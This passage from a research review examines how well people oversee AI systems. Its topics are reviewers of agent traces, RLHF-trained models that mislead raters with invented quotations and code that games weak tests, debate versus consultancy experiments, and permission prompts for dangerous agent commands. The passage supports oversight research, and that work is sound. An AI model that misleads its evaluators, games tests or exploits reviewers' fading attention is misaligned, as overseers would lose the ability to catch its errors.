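When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's approach made sense. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." In the aquarium task, a sensible plan is to find the pass price and the daily price, multiply the daily price by four visits and subtract. The agent can follow that plan and still be wrong because it guessed one of the prices. A reviewer who asks "would I have done it this way?" will say yes whether the answer is right or wrong. Rereading the plan therefore adds no evidence about the answer, and, as in the diffusion model, extra time doesn't help.

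A trace also makes it easier to see what the agent did than what it left out, because a list of completed steps doesn't draw attention to a page the agent never read. In the recipe task, the agent often failed to scroll down to the section on appetizers, although the section's heading was visible. Participants found the specification useful partly because it showed what the agent had been unable to find. It also led them back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and two for the citation summary.

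The researchers prepared the new display's annotations by hand and followed the trace even where it was wrong, so if the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the reviewer saw a green tick beside it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these ticks may have contributed to the higher confidence. Reviewers also tended to check parts where a check gives a clear result, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere.

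### Answers trained to win approval

A trace can mislead by accident, but training can also favour misleading accounts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to produce outputs rated highly by people or by a second model that imitates them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training made wrong outputs harder to catch. In one task, 35 people judged a model's answers to questions about long passages, which they could consult. In the other, ten computer science and engineering students judged whether programs were correct, and could write and run their own tests.

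| Task and training signal | Time limit | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, ratings specific to the task | 3 minutes | 41% | 65% |
| Reading questions, general ratings of chatbots | 3 minutes | 47% | 70% |
| Programming, two simple tests standing in for human ratings | 10 minutes | 30% | 48% |

The models became more persuasive but hardly more accurate. On the reading questions, the trained model invented or selected supporting quotations and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The model trained on the programming task wrote tangled code that passed the simple tests reviewers tend to write. In one example, a faulty program passed all four of a reviewer's tests but only 27% of the full set.

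Wen and colleagues never varied the time limit, so they did not test whether more time would have helped. More time probably would have helped on the reading questions, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly 15 minutes to read, and reviewers used all three minutes they were allowed. Other people had established the correct answers without a time limit. The case for more time is weaker for the programs. Reviewers spent an average of 9.3 minutes on the trained model's programs and 9.0 minutes on those the model wrote before training, yet they made more mistakes on the trained model's programs. One test with an unusual input could have exposed the fault, but ten more minutes of simple tests might only have made reviewers more confident.

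There is serious doubt about how the models came to be misleading. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that training had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of examples lacked enough information to answer the question. The rating model never saw the passage, so it could reward arguments for being plausible but not for being correct. When they fixed both problems and used a newer model with the general ratings, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they found no sign that the model was exploiting its ratings.

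They did not repeat the human study or the other two training set-ups. The acceptance rates are therefore still good evidence that people with a few minutes to check can miss persuasive errors, but much weaker evidence that ordinary training makes models produce such errors.

### Looking things up without knowing the subject

Plenty of time and web access don't make up for missing expertise either. In *GPQA* (2023), David Rein and colleagues gave difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry to skilled people from other fields. These non-experts had unrestricted web access and spent more than half an hour per question on average, but got only 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They were answering questions rather than checking an AI's answers, but a reviewer who can't work out the right answer has to judge the AI's answer in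 some other way.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well people check AI answers. They gave each of 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question came with an answer from GPT-4, which participants knew was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". Participants researched each question online for about 20 minutes. They scored 74%, or 73% if GPT-4 also suggested what to look up, compared with the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer.

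Participants became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. An outsider can find pages that match parts of an argument more easily than the one exception that defeats it. GPT-4's research suggestions did not solve this problem. When its answer was wrong, experts judged that at least one of its six suggestions could lead a layperson towards the right answer, but often fewer than half could. A reviewer who followed all six would have spent much of the 20 minutes on points that didn't matter.

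Later participants, who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer, scored only slightly higher than those on a flat fee (74–75% compared with 72–74%). The instructions also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus, but it suggests that motivation can't replace knowledge of the subject.

### Critiques that save or redirect time

A second AI can point out possible flaws to a reviewer who doesn't know where to look. William Saunders and colleagues tried this in 2022 with text summaries. According to *FindTheFlaws* (2025), people who saw model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone.

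Critiques may also save time. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) describes an experiment in which people answered exam questions, criticised answers, or criticised other critiques. On an English test, people took an average of 22.4 minutes to answer the questions and 15.5 minutes to criticise other critiques. On a mathematics test, accuracy rose from 53% when people criticised answers to 56% when they criticised other critiques. The gain is modest, but people in this experiment did not lose accuracy by working faster.

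Reviewers' accuracy depends heavily on the kind of help they get. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people fact-check sentences written by Google's Gemini, focusing on 280 about which an AI fact-checker was unsure. Showing only the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations raised people's accuracy from 71% to 79% where its verdict was correct. Where its verdict was wrong, their accuracy was no worse, at 64% compared with 62% unaided. Also showing the verdict and its reasoning led people to follow the verdict when it was wrong.

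The benefit of quotations disappeared in a later round. By then, unaided raters had improved from 75% to 83% on the full set of sentences, and help that included a verdict and a confidence score made raters less accurate on the uncertain ones. Jain and colleagues attribute the unaided raters' improvement to practice. Raters also worked more slowly in that round, completing about 13 ratings an hour compared with 25 in the first, which may explain part of the improvement. The two rates don't cover identical conditions, so the effects of practice and slower work can't be separated.

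*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with help from newer models. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks that included spotting deception and unsafe plans. On the items that Anthropic's Sonnet got wrong, panels of three people were right 37% of the time unaided, but only 21% when the model gave them three possible answers with reasons. Another form of help, in which Gemini split up the task and usually filled in the parts, reduced the figure from 36% to 22%.

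Overall accuracy hardly changed in either case, because people also made fewer mistakes where the model was right. This trade-off is bad for oversight. Unaided panels recognised 90% of one set of unsafe agent plans, while assisted panels recognised 81% or 85%. Shi and colleagues did not assign people to conditions at random, so the help may not account for the whole difference. Still, the findings suggest that a critique is safer when it points the reviewer to evidence than when it gives them an answer to accept.

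### Proofs, papers and code from stronger models

Wen and colleagues tested models with seven billion parameters, which was small even for 2024. Models now write research mathematics, and their errors have become less obvious. *K2-Horizon* (2026) notes that an AI-assisted paper can read well and still contain a fundamental flaw that takes an expert a long time to find.

AI checkers have started to find mistakes that human reviewers missed. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated 50 theorem statements into a language that a computer can check, and reviewed the results. Repeated AI audits then found translation mistakes in 11 of the 50. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the AI checker OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 mathematics preprints released by OpenAI. Experts confirmed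 the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions still held after revision.

Surviving further review is evidence that a result is correct, but reviews vary in depth. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026. It found no confirmed substantive error remaining in any principal result, but some assessments went much deeper than others, and reviewers had only partly checked several of the earlier results the proofs depend on.

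A checker saves experts the most time when most of its warnings are real. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed 29 proofs that an AI had flagged as faulty and confirmed 26. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts confirmed 263 of 316 possible mistakes flagged in 60 published AI papers. Only 10% and 17% of the warnings, respectively, were false. These figures don't measure how many errors the checkers missed, and a reviewer who reads only flagged items will miss those errors too.

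Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested how many errors AI reviewers catch by planting 100 in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, made by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. Combining systems probably produces more false warnings for people to read, but Litvak did not count them.

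AI reviewers can lack knowledge just as people do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a small test with Python functions that each contained one planted bug. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending partly on how much knowledge of the field was needed to spot the bug. For example, an insurance calculation that always divides by 365 days looks sound to anyone who doesn't know the industry's convention. Similarly, a critic reading the web shop's code could approve deleting the orders table if only the staff know that they still use it. The developer's time is better spent on such facts than on repeating the critic's checks.

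Mathematicians can go further and leave the checking of individual steps to a program. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes how this works in Lean, a language in which the computer verifies that each step of a proof follows logically. People then mainly need to check that the formal statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof, means what it should. A careless check can still miss some shortcuts. One audit rejected 19 of the 44 proofs Lean had accepted, because those 19 used a placeholder that makes Lean assume a result. The 11 mistranslated theorems show that checking the formal statement is not easy, even though there is less to read.

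### Deciding when to stop looking

A reviewer who controls the pace must also decide when to stop. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study often redid the agent's task, and several said they would not make that effort in everyday use. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI that writes 100 mathematics papers a day, 99 of them correct. A mathematician could spend every day confirming that papers are correct and still miss the flawed one.

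Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how long a sensible reviewer would keep checking. In this model, q is the share of drafts that are flawed, κ is the average time needed to find a flaw that is there, R is the time needed to repair it, and c is the later cost of missing it, also in minutes:

best checking time = κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

Below the threshold q†, checking costs more than it saves. Lijo's example uses κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, which puts the threshold at 0.85%.

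| Share of drafts flawed | Best checking time | Catch rate | Share of all drafts that are flawed and get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

As the AI improves from 10% to 1% flawed drafts, the reviewer saves over 11 minutes per draft, but just as many flaws get through. The reviewer has no deadline, but has less reason to check when flaws are rarer.

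The calculation assumes that the reviewer counts all the time lost to a missed flaw, even though someone else often loses that time. If the reviewer loses only 60 of the 600 minutes, the threshold rises to 10%, and checking drafts of which 2% are flawed would take the reviewer more time than it saves them. The reviewer must also know how often the AI makes mistakes. Someone who believes that 1% of drafts are flawed when 10% are would check for less than a minute and miss about 85% of the flaws.

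Lijo tested this last prediction on an AI reviewer, which checked business briefs containing nine figures each. When told that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate. People may respond less sharply to a stated error rate, and they rarely receive one. An organisation would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no flaws in any of them to establish with 95% confidence that flaws are rarer than the 0.85% threshold.

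## Debate experiments: judging arguments live and in writing

The freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers online had to find the objections themselves, whereas in a debate a second expert has a reason to raise them. Researchers have tested debates with judges who had 90 seconds, five minutes or unlimited time, and with judges who could question the experts or only read what they wrote. Longer time limits alone did not make debates useful. One team found that judges who could ask questions and judges who could only read were equally accurate.

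### Two experts or one

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable experts argue for opposite answers to a question, each trying to convince a judge who knows less than either of them. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, telling the truth is the best way to win, and developers could train a model to be truthful by rewarding it for winning debates.

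In the web shop, one copy of a model might argue that the orders table is redundant while another argues that the shop still uses it. The second copy could quote a query from that morning's log, so the developer would need to check only one line instead of reading the whole log.

The usual baseline for debate is consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). A single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. The judge can question this expert but hears from nobody else. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human ratings, in which a model learns to sound right to people who can't tell whether it is.

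Wrong answers are far more common in both arrangements than in most review work, so accuracy in these experiments doesn't translate directly into a catch rate. A judge with 84% accuracy on both sound and flawed items would catch about 17 of the web shop's 20 flawed changes but also reject about 157 of the 980 sound ones.

### More reading time, but no better answers

Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Many of the texts are science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words, so people can't answer from general knowledge. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 writers produced short arguments for a right and a wrong answer to each question, with supporting quotations. Then 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose between the two answers.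 They could look at the story for 90 seconds and then had another 30 seconds to choose. Depending on the round, they saw only the story, the story with the quotations, or the story with both quotations and arguments.

Workers were most accurate with the quotations alone and least accurate with only the story, so the arguments brought no clear benefit. The time limit doesn't seem to be the reason. With the arguments on screen, the median worker answered after 57 seconds, and workers who took longer on average were no more accurate. In pilot rounds, the researchers tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds and found virtually no difference in performance.

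But the pay gave people a reason to hurry whatever the time limit. They earned $0.15 per question, plus $0.40 for each correct answer. At 65% accuracy, a worker who spends 90 seconds on each question earns $16.40 an hour, and one who spends 60 seconds earns $24.60. The pay may have pressured people to hurry more than the time limit did. If so, raising the limit to 120 seconds would do little, and the pilots can't show how well people would have done if they had wanted to use the extra time.

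The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments and allowed five minutes for each judgement. The researchers based this limit on a pilot in which judges read the arguments with no time limit and then had up to five minutes with the story. The better half of those judges took a median of 73 seconds to judge the opening arguments, 56 seconds for the counter-arguments and 117 seconds once they had the story, so five minutes was more than most of them needed. A company could set the time limit for an approval prompt the same way, by timing its reviewers without a limit and then allowing more than most of them used.

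The arguments still didn't help. The 16 judges in the main experiment always had the story and the quotations, but saw the arguments only in some rounds.

| After the counter-arguments | Without arguments | With arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, weak incentive to abstain | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Wrong, weak incentive to abstain | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| Correct, strong incentive to abstain | 66.7% | 64.7% |
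| Wrong, strong incentive to abstain | 13.7% | 13.3% |

None of the differences due to the arguments was statistically significant. With only a weak incentive to abstain, judges who read the arguments were more often confidently wrong.

Lack of time can't easily explain this result. Michael and colleagues suggest that the judges didn't need the debaters enough, because they could learn as much by skimming the story. They also point out that the exchange ended after a fixed number of turns, so a debater could make a false claim in the last turn without having to defend it.

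### An hour with the debaters

In 2019, a team at OpenAI tried debates about physics puzzles. One puzzle was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate. Its early debates were free exchanges of short messages. They did not work reliably, even when capable, motivated judges could question the debaters and spent about an hour.

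The dishonest debater often avoided being pinned down by ignoring a question, claiming not to understand it or asking a new one. Ambiguity made this easier. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside, "the displacement due to the iceberg" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and air together. A debater could use one meaning to defend one step of an argument and the other to defend the next. Another half-hour of this gives the judge more text but hardly any better evidence.

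The team responded by narrowing the question the judge had to decide. Both debaters now made their claims at the same time and then raised objections. They continued with one disputed claim, broke it into smaller claims, and repeated the process until one narrow point remained. For example, if a debater falsely claims that there are nine primes up to 20, the dispute might narrow to whether there are five up to 10, and then to whether there are two between 5 and 10. The judge can settle that point in seconds, provided everyone agrees on whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5.

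To fix such meanings, the team let each debater cross-examine a separate copy of the opponent, which could not coordinate its answers with the copy in the debate. A dishonest debater then had to keep to one meaning or contradict itself in front of the judge. The cross-examination took place outside the main exchange and used the judge's time only when a debater quoted the answers, so the debaters could investigate at length while the human judge still decided quickly.

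A dishonest debater could still build an argument so large that the honest debater knew it contained an error but couldn't say where. Michael and colleagues did not find this a significant problem in debates about stories, where a debater can often settle a point by quoting a sentence. The problem could well return in debates about a change that touches hundreds of files.

### When the judge decides to stop

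In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges saw only the excerpts of the story that the debaters chose to quote. The 19 participants, who took turns as judges and debaters, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. Debaters wrote up to 750 characters per turn. After each round, the judge could ask questions, state how likely each answer was, and either continue or end the debate.

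Participants could log in and take their turns whenever they liked, although the researchers set aside hours each week for debaters to work at the same time. The exchange could therefore be almost live, but judges had unlimited time to think about what they read and could still ask questions.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 |
| Judge chose the right answer | 84% | 74% |
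| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Share of the story quoted | 3.5% | 5.8% |

Debate was more accurate and shorter than consultancy. The evidence for the difference in accuracy is not especially strong (p = 0.04), and the researchers collected the consultancies later, with a somewhat different group of participants. When GPT-4 replaced the experts, judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 was bad at finding new quotations and at defending wrong answers.

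To discourage judges from prolonging debates until they had seen most of the story, Michael and colleagues scored them as follows:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05 × t

Here p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. For judges whose stated confidence is accurate, the first term averages −0.47 if they stop at 90% confidence and −0.40 if they stop at 92%. A round that raises confidence from 90% to 92% therefore gains about 0.07, more than the 0.05 penalty for continuing, so a judge who wanted the best score would usually continue until almost certain or until further rounds stopped being informative.

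Judges often stopped sooner. In six of the 24 debates where they chose the wrong answer (25%), they had ended the debate after a single round, before either debater could answer the other's opening statement. In another two, they stopped immediately after changing their minds, so neither debater could respond to their new reasoning. Michael and colleagues propose requiring one more round in both situations. If that had corrected all eight errors, accuracy would have risen from 84% to 90%.

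That is the best case, because an extra round can also lead a judge to abandon a correct answer. We would also need to know how often judges who stopped after one round were right to tell whether stopping early causes errors. Easy questions probably lead to short debates, so even a high success rate after one round would not show that stopping there is safe.

These judges earned an hourly wage whatever their score, so they had no financial reason to hurry. Michael and colleagues suggest that the time and effort of another round was enough to discourage them from continuing. A reviewer working through a queue with no time limit faces the same temptation to decide early. Making reviewers wait for the other side's reply before they decide may work better than telling them to take as long as they need.

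More time would not have prevented all the errors. In 11 of the 24, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence, so rereading the transcript could not have revealed it. In nine, the judge had overlooked a clear argument by the honest debater and might have caught it by reading more slowly. Some debates fall into both groups.

### Does asking questions help?

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested two forms of debate between language models. In a "static" debate, the judge read the finished transcript and chose an answer, while in an "interactive" debate the judge could comment or ask a question after each round. Every debate lasted three rounds, partly to keep judges from stopping too early. The 21 judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions, spread about equally over static and interactive forms of debate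 and consultancy.

Judges were right about 88% of the time in both kinds of debate and 78% of the time in consultancies. The equal result for debates surprised the researchers, who had expected questions to help judges steer the debate towards what they were unsure about. But with roughly 240 judgements in each condition, the experiment could have missed a true difference of up to about six percentage points in either direction.

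Questions may have added so little because models that failed to find the decisive sentence for their opening arguments also failed to find it when asked. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. The debater had left a judge's question unanswered in only 5%.

In informal trials by Michael and colleagues, however, debates were more confusing when judges could not comment and the debaters decided when to finish. These debates often ended too early because honest debaters overestimated how convincing they had been. Khan and colleagues avoided this by fixing the number of rounds. A judge's questions may matter most when the debaters have no other way to know that the judge is still confused.

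More rounds do not always help, either. Khan and colleagues had language models judge debates of up to six rounds and found that the extra rounds did not improve accuracy. A weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, became much worse after the second round. Accuracy in consultancies did improve with more rounds, perhaps because repeated questioning made the judge less inclined to agree with the consultant. Human judges might respond differently, since the AI judges were more easily swayed than people by the length and order of arguments.

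### Questioning an expert who is wrong

One attraction of live oversight is that people can question an AI system directly. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this kind of questioning with 68 people, half of whom held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims about the disease, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. Each person gave an initial answer, exchanged messages with either one or two AI advisers over three rounds, and then answered again. Sessions took about 11 minutes on average.

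Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged. But consultancy had two large effects that nearly cancel out in the average. The last two rows below combine the results Rahman and colleagues report for people who initially agreed with the consultant and people who initially disagreed.

| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (448 sessions) | 63% | 70% |
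| Consultancy, all (448) | 61% | 60% |
| Consultant argued for the right answer (218) | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant argued for the wrong answer (230) | 61% | 37% |

People who spoke to a consultant defending the wrong answer were worse at rejecting that answer afterwards than they had been on their own, even though they could ask whatever they wanted. A developer who asks the agent to justify a suspicious deletion faces a similar risk, especially if the agent is the only source of information about the table.

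A dishonest consultant can also answer every question and still leave out the fact that matters. When judges in Khan and colleagues' study got a consultancy wrong, 74% of the time they had failed to extract the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. If a consultant says that the story contains nothing against its position, the judge can't tell whether that is true, but an opponent who has read the story can.

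Among judges with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15 points higher after a debate than after a consultancy. Among sceptics, it was about five points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Reading first and discussing afterwards

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) combined finished debates with live conversation. People judged unfamiliar claims about science and technology, such as whether the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 had argued the opposing sides in advance. Each debate had three rounds of at most 100 words per speaker, so a person could read one in about three minutes.

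Among the 92 people who answered before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Another 80 people chatted live with a single consultant. Their accuracy went from 51% to 49%, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

The readers had two opposing experts and the chatters had one, so the experiment doesn't show that reading beats live conversation. The readers also started unusually low, which left them more room to improve. After the sessions, they were nine points ahead of the chatters, which is within the 95% margin of about 15 points either way.

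Combining these readers with two other groups, who read the same kind of debate before a discussion, gives a better estimate of the effect of reading a debate. Across all 324 people, reading a debate raised accuracy from 48% to 59%.

The discussions did little to improve accuracy. One group of 127 people split into small chat rooms and discussed the claim for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. They were right 63% of the time after reading the debate and 62% after the discussion. In the other group, each person deliberated with two language models, and accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, which could be chance.

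Combining independent judgements worked somewhat better. Carro and colleagues combined the answers of three people who had read the same debate but had not conferred. A majority vote was right 62.5% of the time and a vote weighted by confidence 65%, compared with 59% for individuals. Khan and colleagues found that pooling up to six judges in this way raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

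Pooling suits asynchronous review because three people can read the same transcript on different days. But it triples the reviewing hours, and all three readers will miss a flaw that neither debater mentioned.

Judges' confidence can also help decide which items deserve more time. In Khan and colleagues' static debates, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their judgements, and 94% of those were correct. A company could accept such judgements and send the rest to someone with more time. It would need to test the threshold first, because confidence is less reliable near the top of the scale. Michael and colleagues' judges were right only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure.

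AI judges could ease the limit on human review time, but the evidence so far is mixed. Rahman and colleagues found that language models imitating people with different beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70% for human judges. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a change that was not statistically significant. The accuracy of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. These models often knew the answer beforehand, so they had less to learn from a debate and were more likely to be misled by it.

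### Hearing an argument instead of reading it

All of these debates, including the interactive ones, took place in writing. A person who supervises a system by voice, or sits in a meeting where someone defends its output, also has to keep up with speech. The longest transcripts Khan and colleagues allowed were 900 words, which would take six minutes to hear at an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute. Many adults could read them in about four minutes, and a reader can also go back to check a quotation.

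In 1976, the psychologists Shelly Chaiken and Alice Eagly gave students an easy or a difficult version of the same persuasive message as text, audio or video. Students who read the difficult version understood it better and were more persuaded by it than those who heard or watched it. The easy version was most persuasive on video and least persuasive in writing. People reviewing an agent's plan might therefore find a complicated but correct objection less persuasive when they hear it than when they read it, and a simple but wrong reassurance more persuasive.

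Norman Miller and colleagues also found in 1976 that faster speakers persuaded people more and seemed more credible. Stephen Smith and David Shaffer showed in 1991 that the effect depends on what listeners already believe. Fast speech made a message more persuasive to listeners who disagreed with it and less persuasive to those who agreed, apparently because it left them less opportunity to think about the arguments. For an overseer, having less opportunity to think is a greater concern than which way the verdict shifts.

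A speaker's manner seems to do little to reveal lies, so seeing and hearing the speaker may not be worth the loss of control. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of 206 documents, covering 24,483 judges, and found that people told lies from truths correctly 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People did worse with only a silent picture than when they could hear the speaker. These studies concern human liars, and a synthetic voice may not show any strain when its words are false.

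Even in written debates, the time a debater takes to respond can be a cue. Michael and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often took longer to write their turns, so they showed judges the two speeches only after both had been submitted. Someone watching live would have seen the delay, and it might have helped them judge the debate, though with an AI debater a delay could just as well come from a busy server.

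### Separating pace, questions and manner

In "live" judging, the system sets the pace, the judge can ask questions, and the judge may see or hear how the speaker behaves. These three features can have different effects. The debate experiments vary the first two in several combinations and leave out the third.

| Experiment | Time for the judge | Questions to the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | 90 seconds, plus 30 to decide | No |
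| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | 5 minutes per judgement | No |
| Michael and colleagues | No limit; the judge ends the debate | Yes |
| Khan and colleagues, static | Three finished rounds | No |
| Khan and colleagues, interactive | Three rounds, one at a time | Yes |
| Rahman and colleagues | Three rounds; about 11 minutes on average | Yes |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | Three finished rounds | No |

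The experiments at the top and middle of the table differ in more than the time judges had. Michael and colleagues also hid the story, allowed more rounds and let the judge ask questions. Any of these changes could account for their better result, so the comparison doesn't show that judges need unlimited time. Khan and colleagues' static debates worked well without questions, so the hidden story and the longer exchange are more likely explanations than the questions.

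None of these experiments assigned judges at random to follow the same debate live or to read it afterwards. Their evidence on live judging is therefore indirect. A direct test would need four groups of judges for each debate:

- Questioners take part live, can ask questions, and must decide when the debate ends.
- Watchers see the same messages appear at the same moments, including the questions and answers, but can't ask anything.
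- Timed readers get the finished transcript for exactly as long as the live debate lasted.
- Free readers get the transcript with no limit.

If questioners did better than watchers, the advantage would come from getting answers to their own questions. Watchers and timed readers have the same total time, so a difference between them would show the effect of being able to reread and skip. Comparing timed readers with free readers would show the effect of extra time. A fifth group could listen to the messages read aloud at the watchers' pace, to test the effect of voice.

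Such an experiment would need about 670 independent judgements in each of the four written conditions, or roughly 2,700 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 84% and 78% accuracy. That is more than six times the 413 sessions that Michael and colleagues collected, but less than half of the 6,476 judgements that Khan and colleagues gathered over their whole project with AI debaters. The researchers would also have to pay judges by the hour and record how long each one spent, since the Mechanical Turk workers left a third of their 90 seconds unused.

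## Experiments on catching an agent's harmful action as it happens

Someone supervising a running agent usually expects everything to be fine and often has other work to do, whereas a debate judge knows that one side is wrong and has the job of finding out which. In the largest experiment on such supervision, about six people in seven approved a dangerous command. People did much better in smaller experiments where harmful requests were common and judging them was the main task.

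### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Approving the prompt did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

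Only 143 testers (13.6%, with a 95% interval from about 11.5% to 15.7%) refused the command they were shown. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the check disagreed, which is enough to work out how many commands were stopped by both, by only one, or by neither.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
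| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second safeguard. Requiring approval from both the check and the tester would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the check's, so the commands that were hard for the check were apparently hard for people too.

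Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised the length of the sessions or the position of the swapped prompt. If careful testers worked slowly and answered fewer prompts, the late group would contain fewer of them, and the rate would fall even if nobody's attention had faded.

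Suppose, for illustration, that careful testers refuse 30% of dangerous commands and careless ones refuse 4%. A group with equal numbers of each would refuse 17%. For the rate to fall to 5% without anyone changing their behaviour, careful testers would have to make up only about 4% of the late group. With these numbers, selection would have to be extreme to explain the whole drop, but milder selection could still exaggerate it.

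Anthropic gives no human false-alarm rate, so it is also unclear whether testers became worse at telling harmful actions from harmless ones or just less willing to refuse. If early testers refused 3% of harmless prompts, as ordinary users of the tool do, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.9. If late testers also refused 3%, their sensitivity was only 0.2. If they refused only 0.5%, it was still 0.9 and only their response bias had changed.

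The setting could have pushed the results either way. Testers may have been less careful because they had no code of their own to protect, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do real harm. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care. Anthropic was also testing its own product with commands that it considered clearly dangerous, and it doesn't say how many different ones it used. A check looks better when it is tested on the kinds of command its developers built it to block. A fairer selection would probably still show a gap, though perhaps one smaller than 75 percentage points. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) says Anthropic had reported that the check missed 17% of dangerous actions in real use and wrongly stopped 0.4% of safe ones.

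The experiment is good evidence against quick approval in the middle of other work, but much weaker evidence about unhurried review. Anthropic published no decision times, so readers can't tell whether the testers who refused had looked for longer, and no group had the sole task of examining the command. Anthropic still recommends human review of the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

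### When judging requests is the main task

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones and allowed 94% of the necessary ones. They spent 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, about eight seconds each.

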